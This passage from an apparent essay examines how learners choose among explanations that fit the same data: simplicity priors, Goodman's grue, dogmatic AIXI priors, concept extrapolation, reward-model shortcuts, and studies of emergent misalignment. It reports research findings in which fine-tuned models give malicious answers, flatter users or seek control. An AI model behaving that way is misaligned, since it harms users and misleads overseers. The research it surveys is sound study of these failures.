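The earlier simplicity prior gave half its weight to rules that name one of twenty features and half to rules that join two. Suppose a developer adds the word "fine", meaning that the owner benefits or has agreed. The rule "either" then takes one word, as "benefits" and "agreed" do. A single word for "both" would shorten that rule instead. The table gives the percentage probability of each rule, and of the owner approving of the tariff switch, after the same verdicts.

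| Words added | "benefits" | "agreed" | "both" | "either" | Approves of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| One for "either" | 32.7 | 32.7 | 1.8 | 32.7 | 65.5 |
| One for "both" | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 1.8 | 34.5 |
| One for each | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

One word in the description language can change the probability that the owner would approve of the switch, raising it from one half to about two thirds or lowering it to about one third, even though she has said nothing new. When every rule has its own word, all the rules are equally simple and the prior is uniform.

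A developer could reasonably insist on the words people use, since people tend to have short words for things they often need to mention. That would probably improve the assistant's guesses, but the improvement would come from what people have found worth naming, not from shortness itself.

### Goodman's "grue"

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the problem harder to avoid by inventing the words "grue" and "bleen". Something is grue if it is green up to a certain future date and blue afterwards, and bleen if it is blue first and green afterwards. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green". "Emeralds are green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" needs a date. But for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs the date, because it means grue up to then and bleen afterwards. The lesson, according to the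 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), is that we need to separate predicates that people can project onto new cases from those they can't.

Kelly extends the point to the way instruments record data. If a sensor reports green as 0 and blue as 1, an object that stays green produces a string of zeros. If the sensor reports bleen as 0 and grue as 1, the same object produces ones up to the date and zeros afterwards. With the second sensor, a learner that expects the simplest string will expect the object to turn blue on that date.

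In the two-feature example, recoding can break the tie between "benefits" and "agreed". Suppose the assistant's sensors report whether an action benefits the owner and whether its two features match, as they do in every action she has judged. "Benefits" still takes one word, but "agreed" must now be defined as "benefits her and the features match, or doesn't benefit her and they don't match". The assistant therefore chooses "benefits" and switches her tariff. If the sensors report agreement and matching instead, the assistant chooses "agreed" and buys the useless warranty.

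### When the learner also acts

Rathmanner and Hutter wrote in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that Solomonoff's work arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference, and that adding decision theory produces intelligence. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines the two by giving every computable environment a prior weight that depends on its description length and taking the action with the highest expected reward.

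Changing the language changes the number of errors in Solomonoff's predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI's behaviour has no such protection. Their "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow almost any policy:

1. Choose a policy, such as never doing anything the owner hasn't requested.
2. Imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but gives it a reward of zero for ever once it does anything else.
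3. Give this environment, say, ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments.

As long as the agent follows the policy, both possibilities predict the same observations, so the odds stay at 10 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected value of departing from the policy is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If following the policy is always worth more than 0.1, the agent never departs from it and never finds out that the threat was imaginary.

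By Leike and Hutter's bound, the language that produces this prior makes programs in the original language at most 4 bits longer. In another of their examples, AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, but a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only one in three right, while random guessing would get half right.

An assistant with such a prior would never switch the tariff, so it would never get the feedback on switching that Solomonoff's guarantee requires. Extra exploration can remove the dependence on the description language in the long run, but Leike and Hutter warn that the known method requires actions the agent itself expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

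They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and a developer would be unlikely to choose one by accident. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution his approach required turned out not to exist. Developers could insist on a language with a short interpreter on some reference machine, but they would then have to choose the reference machine.

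### The vocabulary behind weakness

Bennett cites Leike and Hutter's result as evidence that simplicity is subjective. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* goes further and argues that, without a restricted vocabulary, every constraint can take an equally simple form. In Bennett's theory, a fact is the set of states in which it is true. Suppose one fact is true in states 1, 2 and 4, and another in states 1, 3 and 4. Both are true only in states 1 and 4. A vocabulary that contains every possible fact includes one that is true in exactly those two states. Any combination of facts can therefore be replaced by a single fact, so length can't distinguish between constraints.

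Real vocabularies are finite, so some constraints need longer descriptions than others. Bennett argues that engineers and natural selection both favour versatile vocabularies, in which weak constraints have short descriptions. Simplicity would then correlate with good generalisation without causing it. Bennett compares this to the high death rate among ambulance passengers, which is due to their injuries rather than the ambulance. The explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it by argument rather than experiment.

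By the theory's definitions, a constraint's weakness depends partly on the vocabulary, although Bennett presents it as a matter of what the constraint does rather than how it is written. Suppose the vocabulary in the earlier purchase example (cheap, for the kitchen, arrives today) gains a fourth fact, "ideal", meaning that the other three are all true. The statement "cheap and for the kitchen" has four completions, because a completion can include or omit each of the two remaining facts. "Ideal" has eight, because three facts remain. "Ideal" therefore counts as the weaker statement, even though every ideal purchase is cheap and for the kitchen.

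Counting only complete descriptions of a purchase fixes this problem, but the count still depends on how finely the vocabulary divides the cases. Suppose the assistant distinguishes either ten kinds of useless purchase that the owner has agreed to, such as warranties and magazine subscriptions, or ten kinds of beneficial action that she hasn't agreed to. The table shows how many kinds of action each rule permits.

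| Rule | Original four kinds | Useless purchases split into ten | Unagreed benefits split into ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either" | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| "benefits" | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| "agreed" | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| "both" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Bennett's formula, "benefits" and "agreed" each start with a 1 in 2 chance of excluding nothing the owner wants. Splitting the useless purchases lowers the chance for "benefits" to 1 in 1,024 but leaves it at 1 in 2 for "agreed", even though nothing about the owner has changed.

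Weakness ranks "either" first however the vocabulary divides the cases, because "either" permits everything the other rules permit. This is an advantage over simplicity, whose ranking of "either" and "both" can change when a single word is added to the vocabulary. But the advantage holds only when one rule permits everything the other does. Two detailed accounts of a person's wishes will usually each permit something the other forbids, and their ranking by weakness then depends on how the vocabulary divides those actions.

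### Features and reference distributions in maximum entropy

The maximum-entropy solution multiplies a reference distribution, or base measure, by an exponential factor that depends on the constraints, as in the training of language models. The four rules in the two-feature example all predict the same verdicts so far, so if the constraints concern only those verdicts, the factor is the same for every rule and cancels. The least committed distribution for the mixed cases is therefore the one the developer started with.

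Whether a reference is uniform depends on how the options are described. Kelly points out that an even split between blue and non-blue is an uneven split between blue, red and yellow. Here are four ways of being even-handed about the owner, in per cent.

| Equal probability for | "benefits" | "agreed" | "both" | "either" | Approves of the switch | Approves of the warranty, once she has objected to the switch |
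|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Approving none, one or two of the mixed cases | 17 | 17 | 33 | 33 | 50 | 33 |
| "either" and anything stricter | 17 | 17 | 17 | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| "both" and anything looser | 17 | 17 | 50 | 17 | 33 | 25 |

The choice of features has a similar effect. The logistic model gave the tariff switch a probability of one half because benefit and agreement had equal weights. Suppose a developer splits agreement into two features, whether the owner clicked "accept" and whether she had read the terms, and the two always match. A slight penalty on the squared weights then makes all three weights equal, at about 0.98. The tariff switch scores 0.98 − 0.98 − 0.98 = −0.98, which gives it a 27 per cent chance of approval, while the useless warranty has a 73 per cent chance.

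Recording agreement in nine ways would reduce the chance for the tariff switch to 9 per cent. In effect, the model counts agreement more heavily because the developer measured it more often. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights wouldn't help, because it is the same however a fixed total is divided among positive weights.

### When the terms themselves break down

In all these examples, the words "benefit" and "agreed" kept their meanings. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, describe what happens when the features that define a word stop occurring together. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain went together. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors can now restart a stopped heart, so people generally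 define death as brain death instead.

Franklin and colleagues call this kind of breakdown model splintering, or value splintering when it makes a goal or reward function invalid. The remedy, concept extrapolation, carries the concept over to the changed conditions while losing as little of its meaning as possible. They think every human concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each is a bundle of correlated features.

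The rule "agreed" could also become ambiguous if the owner installs a program that clicks "accept" for her. Until then, clicking and reading the terms had always gone together, so she never had to say which of them made her agreement count. Now the rule could be extended in at least two ways, by counting any click or by counting only terms she has read.

Stuart Armstrong, who proved the planner theorem with Mindermann, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022) that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. Temperature, for instance, has split into a physical quantity, defined by energy and entropy, and a sensation that neuroscientists study.

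Armstrong also suggested using unlabelled pictures to choose which features to separate. In one task, each labelled picture contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, and both are zeros or both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit, so the pictures contain hundreds of features. If many unlabelled pictures have a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are useful features. If the left and right halves of digits differ instead, other features are more useful.

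An assistant could apply the same idea to actions on which it has no verdict. It would find that benefit and agreement often differ in these actions, while clicking and reading don't. It could then treat clicking and reading as one feature, which would return the logistic forecast to one half. It would split that feature when the two first differ. This partly solves the problem of choosing a vocabulary, but it doesn't tell the assistant which of the two resulting features matters to the owner.

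Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong, asked whether concepts are always splintering, since the Bitcoin blockchain, a growing public record of transactions, is longer almost every day than ever before. Someone might always want a high bank balance, or might want a high balance only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong agreed that splintering is constant, but would ignore reversals like this, which resemble "grue", unless something relevant had changed or the person's behaviour hinted at them. People easily recognise that the blockchain's length is irrelevant, but a learner without human concepts would need some other way to tell.

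If several successors remain plausible, Armstrong would combine them cautiously, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose one plan scores 8 on one reading of the owner's wishes and 1 on another, while a second plan scores 4 on both. The first plan has the higher plain total, 9 to 8, but the second wins when the logarithms are added, by about 2.8 to 2.1. Filan objected that this can't work when the readings are exact opposites, because no plan is good on both. Armstrong accepted that limit and described the method as a placeholder.

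Armstrong doesn't expect the account that best fits the training data to be the right one. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to fill the universe with such videos, which fits the data perfectly. The idea that the videos represent real happy people ranks lower in simplicity or fit, but the AI could reach it much more easily than the idea that they are linked to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If developers can rule out the videos as a goal, the next candidate may be close to what they want. Armstrong told AXRP that he believed this strongly but had no proof.

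### Why value concepts are harder to replace

In August 2026, Armstrong published a series of posts on value generalisation, the ability to extend human values correctly to new situations. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) divides this ability into recognising that a situation is new in a way that matters to values, choosing the features to judge it by, and reaching a good decision that remains open to criticism.

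Armstrong's central claim is that values are harder to generalise than facts. Scientists refined the concept of heat but discarded vitalism, the theory that living things contain a special force, because they no longer needed it to explain the world. An AI can likewise drop any empirical concept that stops being useful. But an AI that is supposed to prevent human suffering can't drop the concept of suffering just because its new model of the world predicts well without it. It has to work out what suffering corresponds to in the new model. Armstrong adds that unlimited observation and computation could settle the empirical questions, but extending values also involves moral choices that observation alone doesn't settle.

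This is a problem for any learner that selects concepts only by how much they shorten its description of the world. If "clicked" predicts deliveries as well as "agreed" does, such a learner may keep only "clicked", even though the owner cares whether they agreed.

Armstrong's claim needs qualifying, because people do sometimes abandon value concepts. Few people would now fight a duel over their honour. But people gave up duelling because they came to care about different things, and better predictions alone would not have been a good enough reason.

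### Whether language models already share human concepts

One reply to Armstrong is that large language models already have the concepts they need. Because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, they may apply words such as "suffering" and "consent" to roughly the same new cases as people do, and be uncertain where people would be. Developers would then not have to invent a vocabulary for people's wishes.

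Armstrong accepts that language models are good at discussing how different values apply to a case, but doubts that they notice when someone has described the case in the wrong terms. The evidence includes a test based on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Anthropic's Claude about a listener who seized a "fellow" by the neck and argued that the fellow was too small, pale and stupid to be human. Claude concluded that the fellow was human. It mentioned Plato's definition and the chicken, but never suggested that the fellow might be a chicken.

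This is weak evidence. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading, and many human readers would probably make the same mistake. People who watch such a scene also receive far more information than a model that reads a few sentences about it.

The success of language models on almost every benchmark, including long tasks, is better evidence for the reply. Armstrong answers that developers can usually train a model to solve a particular benchmark without giving it a general ability. In one of Armstrong's own tests, a classifier had to tell tanks from forests when every training picture of a tank had been taken on a cloudy day. An algorithm called ACE separated the tanks from the darkness of the cloudy weather. But Armstrong thinks a well-trained image model could probably pass too, because it had seen enough tanks and forests. The objection is fair for that test, but critics could use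 it to dismiss almost any success.

Armstrong also claims that language models will probably never generalise as strongly as people do. The research programme doesn't depend on this, and Armstrong thinks the research would be more urgent if the claim were wrong.

A stronger argument is that an AI can know which action people would consider best without choosing it. A model may fully understand the difference between clicking "accept" and agreeing, but its training still has to attach its goal to one of them, and examples where the two always occur together can't determine which.

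## What trained networks do when several explanations fit

A developer who trains a neural network chooses its architecture, starting weights, training algorithm and data. Together these choices act as an implicit prior, which researchers have to find by experiment. Their results so far don't consistently match any one of the three biases.

### Simple functions in untrained networks

A network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes. One way to measure the bias is to set the parameters at random many times and count how often each function comes up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions that answer yes or no for each of the 128 combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and almost all of them give answers that look random. Yet networks with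 random parameters computed simple functions, meaning those whose list of 128 answers compresses well, far more often than complicated ones.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so an unbiased learner would almost always pick a complicated one. Mingard and colleagues found that the networks' bias toward simple functions is strong enough to cancel this growth. When they used this bias as a prior and multiplied it by how well each function fits the data, the result was a good predictor of which functions networks computed after ordinary training.

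A single artificial neuron shows how such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. Code benefit and agreement as +1 or −1, and let the neuron approve an action when

w₁ × benefit + w₂ × agreement + b > 0.

Suppose we draw each of w₁, w₂ and b from a bell curve centred on zero and keep only the settings that reproduce the owner's known verdicts. The table gives the percentage of those settings that produce each rule.

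| Spread of b | "benefits" | "agreed" | "both" | "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b is always 0) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Same as the weights | 36 | 36 | 14 | 14 |
| Far wider than the weights | 29 | 29 | 21 | 21 |

With equal spreads, each one-feature rule is about 2.5 times as common as each two-feature rule. The earlier simplicity prior also favoured one-feature rules, but much more strongly, by 19 to 1. The network's preference depends on how widely the starting values vary, which is a programming decision that has nothing to do with the owner. Mingard and colleagues also found that drawing the starting weights of larger networks from a much wider distribution weakened the preference for simple functions, and the trained networks generalised worse on simple tasks.

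Training seems to add to the effect. Several studies cited in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a 2026 paper discussed below, found that networks learn simpler functions first when trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of making small, repeated corrections.

This is good evidence for a simplicity bias, but mostly in small networks that start from random weights and learn tasks with known answers. In Bennett's tests on 100 networks, simplicity did not predict generalisation on handwritten digits, so the bias need not explain success on a given task. Today's systems for learning human preferences also usually start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, and its weights favour some functions over others in ways that random weights do not.

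### Shortcuts in reward models

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. Tien, He and colleagues (2023) studied how shortcuts affect learned rewards in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In several simulated tasks, the rewards they learned from comparisons predicted new comparisons of the same kind almost perfectly, but agents trained on those rewards performed badly in unfamiliar states. The problem was worse when irrelevant features happened to correlate with the preferences, when the preferences were noisy, and when the learner couldn't observe some of the information.

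The best-known shortcut in language models is length, because a reward model can predict many of people's choices from length alone. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, compared reward scores with three shortcuts: length, tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). The scores of a standard Bradley–Terry reward model correlated strongly with length and noticeably with the other two.

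Their remedy, PRISM, changes the training loss in two ways. For a chosen reply and a rejected one, the usual loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the difference between their scores. PRISM uses

−log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂ × (sum of squared correlations between scores and shortcuts).

K measures how alike the two replies are in length, tone and so on, from close to 0 when they are far apart to 1 when they match exactly. Suppose Δ is 1 and λ₁ is 0.1. If the replies differ greatly, the pair affects the scores with a weight of σ(−1), or 0.269. If they match exactly, the weight is σ(−0.9), or 0.289, about 7.5 per cent more. The model therefore learns slightly more from pairs in which shortcuts such as length can't explain the choice. The second term penalises scores that rise or fall with a shortcut across a whole batch of replies.

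Ye and colleagues trained PRISM on a mixture of eight public preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two replies. The table compares its results, in percentages, with those of a Bradley–Terry model built on the same language model, Llama-3 8B.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
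| Bradley–Terry | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with the three shortcuts, and its average accuracy was 71.0 per cent, slightly better than the best rival's 70.1 per cent. But PRISM was right on 90.6 per cent of the easy comparisons and only 46.9 per cent of the hard ones, where the worse reply has the more attractive style and guessing would get 50 per cent. Evidently, a model whose scores don't correlate with a few named shortcuts can still use other shortcuts, or use the same ones in more complicated ways.

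Someone also has to decide which features are shortcuts. Ye and colleagues extracted length and sycophancy as features, but also creativity and helpfulness, which many people would want in a reply. Whether a feature is a shortcut or part of the goal is a normative question, and no one can settle it from the training comparisons when the shortcut and the goal go together.

We would expect shortcuts from a simplicity bias, since counting characters takes far less computation than judging an argument, but they are weaker evidence for that bias than they seem. Length does predict the recorded choices, so any learner that fits the data should make some use of it. A strict preference for one-feature rules would also have picked length and ignored tone and sycophancy, whereas the Bradley–Terry model's scores correlated with all three. Similarly, the logistic model in the two-feature example divided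 its weight between features that always occurred together.

### Values that come with the base model

Reward models also differ in ways that neither the comparisons nor any obvious shortcut explains. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family of language models. They asked each one 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever and recorded how it scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They compared the rankings of two groups of words used in psychology: "agency" words, about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words, about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

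When the question asked for the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than models built on Gemma did. When it asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama group.

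Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models themselves. If one model gives an answer probability p and another gives it q, log q − log p behaves like a reward that would turn the first model into the second. This follows from the exponential formula for KL-regularised training. Used directly, it gives huge scores to junk answers that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by how often the models use the answer:

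score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

A word whose probability rises from 10 to 60 per cent has a weighted score of 0.63. A fragment whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a weighted score of almost zero, even though its log ratio is much larger (6.9 against 1.8). When this score was used to measure the change from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

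To rule out differences in developers' data and methods, they trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Across several datasets of different sizes, it took around 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap. Even with that many, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, kept a stronger preference for communion words than the other two. A pair of published reward models whose training deliberately preserved more of the base model still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

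Neither simplicity nor weakness naturally explains this. "Love" and "freedom" are both single words, so neither ranking is simpler, and neither permits more than the other. The pattern best fits relative maximum entropy, where a learner keeps its reference distribution unless the data provide evidence for changing it. Few people who compare chatbot replies are asked what the greatest thing is, so their choices provide little evidence about it, and the trained model's answer stays close to the base model's. The fit is only approximate because the training formula had no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model, but making small corrections over two passes through the data had much the same effect.

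The choice of base model could decide what the household assistant does in the mixed cases. The assistant might leave her tariff alone if its base model ranks freedom highly, or switch it for her own good if the base model ranks care highly. This is a guess, because Christian and colleagues tested single-word answers, not actions.

### Training on bad advice in one field

Some surprising evidence about networks' inductive bias comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained chatbots to write code with hidden security flaws. Some of the chatbots then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence to someone fed up with a spouse. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

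A model trained on flawed code can fit the data in at least two ways, by learning to write flawed code or by learning to be harmful in general. People expected the first, but training can produce the second. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict this result. Owain Evans, who helped discover the effect, told 80,000 Hours that no theory he knew of had predicted it either.

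To measure why networks learn the broad explanation, Soligo and colleagues first made cleaner datasets. For a topic such as medicine, finance or extreme sports, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o list subtopics, write harmless questions about each, and give each question a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all became broadly misaligned after training on the wrong answers, though they still wrote coherently. One suggested that doctors should perform unnecessary surgery for the money. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones.

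They then tried to teach only the narrow behaviour. Mixing in good advice on other topics didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad, and when the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, the model hardly learned to give it. What worked was a penalty on changes elsewhere:

loss = −log P(bad medical answers) + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other topics.

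| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1 to 12 with good advice on other topics | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

The network can therefore represent the narrow rule, and learns it only under pressure. Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three forms, from a single list of numbers added to the network's internal activity up to a larger set of added weights. They made these comparisons:

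- Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given size of change. They scaled each solution up and down and measured the loss at every size. The narrow solution generally needed a larger change to do its best, and its best was worse.
- Stability is how well a solution survives damage. They replaced the change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for example, this keeps 80 per cent of x. The narrow solution's loss rose faster at every level of noise.
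- Influence is how much a change of a given size alters the model's predictions on ordinary text. The general solution altered them more.

They also took models that had already learned the narrow rule and continued training them without the KL penalty. The models drifted back to general misalignment.

A model that is harmful everywhere can fit medical data better than one that is harmful only in medicine, possibly because the loss function penalises rare mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model recognises a medical question 98 per cent of the time and then gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, but gives it only 0.01 when it fails to recognise the question. Its average loss is 0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 4.605 = 0.195. A general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.85 has a loss of 0.163. The narrow model does better on most questions, but its rare misses raise its average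 loss above the general model's. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and language models are usually very good at recognising medical questions, so misses may be too rare to matter.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) offers the simpler hypothesis that the training data reward malice in one field and nothing pushes the model to stay well behaved in the others. This explains why broad misalignment is possible, but some inductive bias is needed to explain why a model that began by behaving well would change in fields where it had no examples.

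### Whether the broad solution is simple or weak

On its face, emergent misalignment supports simplicity. "Be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful if the question is medical", and the solution that networks tend to learn also needs a smaller change to their weights. A side result also fits this explanation, since a model trained on a handful of bad medical examples repeated many times, instead of on thousands, could learn the narrow behaviour without a penalty. Two-part description length works similarly, because a general rule shortens the total description only when there are many cases.

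A rule's scope is different from its extension, so advocates of weakness cannot claim the same result as support just because the learned behaviour covers many more situations than the training data did. For example, a model might answer questions in ten fields and be either helpful or harmful in each. The data contain harmful answers in medicine and nothing about the other nine fields.

| Rule | Fields it says something about | Patterns of behaviour it allows |
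|---|---|---|
| Harmful everywhere | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful in medicine, helpful elsewhere | 10 | 1 |
| Harmful in medicine, anything elsewhere | 1 | 2⁹ = 512 |

The last rule is the weakest, since it leaves the other nine fields open. "Harmful everywhere" is as restrictive as a rule can be, because it forbids a helpful answer in every field. Broad behaviour is therefore not evidence that a rule has a large extension, and may be evidence that it has a small one.

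The models' actual behaviour is harder to classify. A model that gives misaligned answers to 40 per cent of general questions gives acceptable answers to the rest. If it answers the same question sometimes helpfully and sometimes harmfully, both kinds of answer would count as permitted under Bennett's measure, and training would have made the model weaker in his sense. Training would not have made it weaker if it always answers some questions harmfully and never does so on others. An average over many questions can't distinguish these cases, but asking each question repeatedly could.

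A small change in the weights doesn't show which explanation is right either. The size of the change depends on the concepts the network already has, just as description length depends on the language used. If pretraining has given the network something close to a concept of harmfulness, using it takes only a small change. Bennett argues that useful vocabularies tend to give weak constraints short forms. If so, a solution might need only a small change because it is weak. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need two solutions where the one with the smaller norm permits less.

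Relative maximum entropy predicts these results worst. A learner that stayed as close as possible to its original behaviour would learn the narrow rule, and networks do learn it when trained with a KL penalty. Without the penalty, they learned the general solution, which differed from the original model about twice as much in KL divergence as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. Training thus seems to favour small changes to the weights, which can cause large changes in behaviour. Learning from comparisons left old preferences in place, but learning from bad advice overturned them, so it is harder to read the reward-model results as a general tendency to keep the original behaviour where the training data don't determine it.

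In a talk about the work, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they had not used the measures to predict how a new model would generalise, and that their suggestions about pretraining were not based on pretraining experiments.

### How far the misalignment spreads

Other researchers have questioned whether networks learn anything as uniform as "be harmful everywhere". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested models on 822 prompts that a malicious model could answer harmfully. They measured how far each prompt lay from the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset,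 and was close to zero in the models before fine-tuning. When they instead told an ordinary model to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent link with distance.

Misalignment depended on the form of the training data as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also dispute the finding of Soligo and colleagues that models trained on different datasets all learn the same internal direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction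 instead raised it to 15.3 per cent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, by comparing a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The more the original model's activity on a test prompt overlapped with its activity on the training prompts, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted the two. At one layer, this overlap accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3 per cent for overlap with random directions. The original model's activity also predicted between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how well behaved the fine-tuned model was on different questions.

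The same team looked for a way to fit the data without the broad effect. They trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, which set how fast the weights change at each stage, but none clearly led to a different solution. On more than 200 test questions, no run scored more than about 5 points out of 100 higher than another on good behaviour while also fitting the training data better. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the worse the model behaved elsewhere. This supports the view that the broad solution is the one networks easily find, at least for that model and dataset.

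Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that stopping training earlier can avoid misalignment. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code, to control for any damage caused by fine-tuning itself. Only two of the twelve became misaligned with both random seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Copies saved during training showed that the models had usually learned the task before misalignment appeared. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last copy saved before it appeared had learned 93 per cent of the task on average.

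This order does not fit the simplicity account well. If "be harmful" is the simpler rule and networks learn simpler functions first, general misalignment should appear before the narrow skill or along with it. One possible explanation is that the change begins near the training data and spreads outwards, so tests on distant questions pick it up late. Small shifts could also have begun earlier and gone unnoticed, because a copy counted as safe if its misalignment was not statistically significant.

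The findings on model size also conflict. Soligo and colleagues saw the effect in every model they tried, even very small ones, while Schreiber and Goldstein saw it consistently only in the largest. Differences in training data and tests probably explain much of this disagreement. Betley and colleagues report that misalignment is stronger in larger models and almost absent in GPT-4o mini. They suggest that a model infers malicious intent behind its training data and applies it elsewhere, which takes more ability than copying bad code. For the wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote on request, that inference would be close to the truth, because "someone is being subtly harmful" briefly and accurately describes how the dataset was made.

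Superficial features account for some of the reported effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after about 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The original result had depended partly on length, which also misleads reward models.

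Misalignment also depends on how complicated a change training can make to the model, but it doesn't simply rise or fall as that limit loosens. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, varied the rank of the added weights, which sets the limit. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, in a range from 2 to 512. If a tight limit on complexity were the whole cause, misalignment should have been highest at the lowest ranks.

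*Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)*, from November, describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested. It adds that the kind of misalignment varies with the data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. Together, these results suggest that a network extends what it has learned to cases that resemble the training data in its own representation. This strong bias is not quite any of the three, but it comes closest to simplicity with pretraining as the description language, provided that a "simple" rule can apply more weakly to cases less like the training data.

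### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

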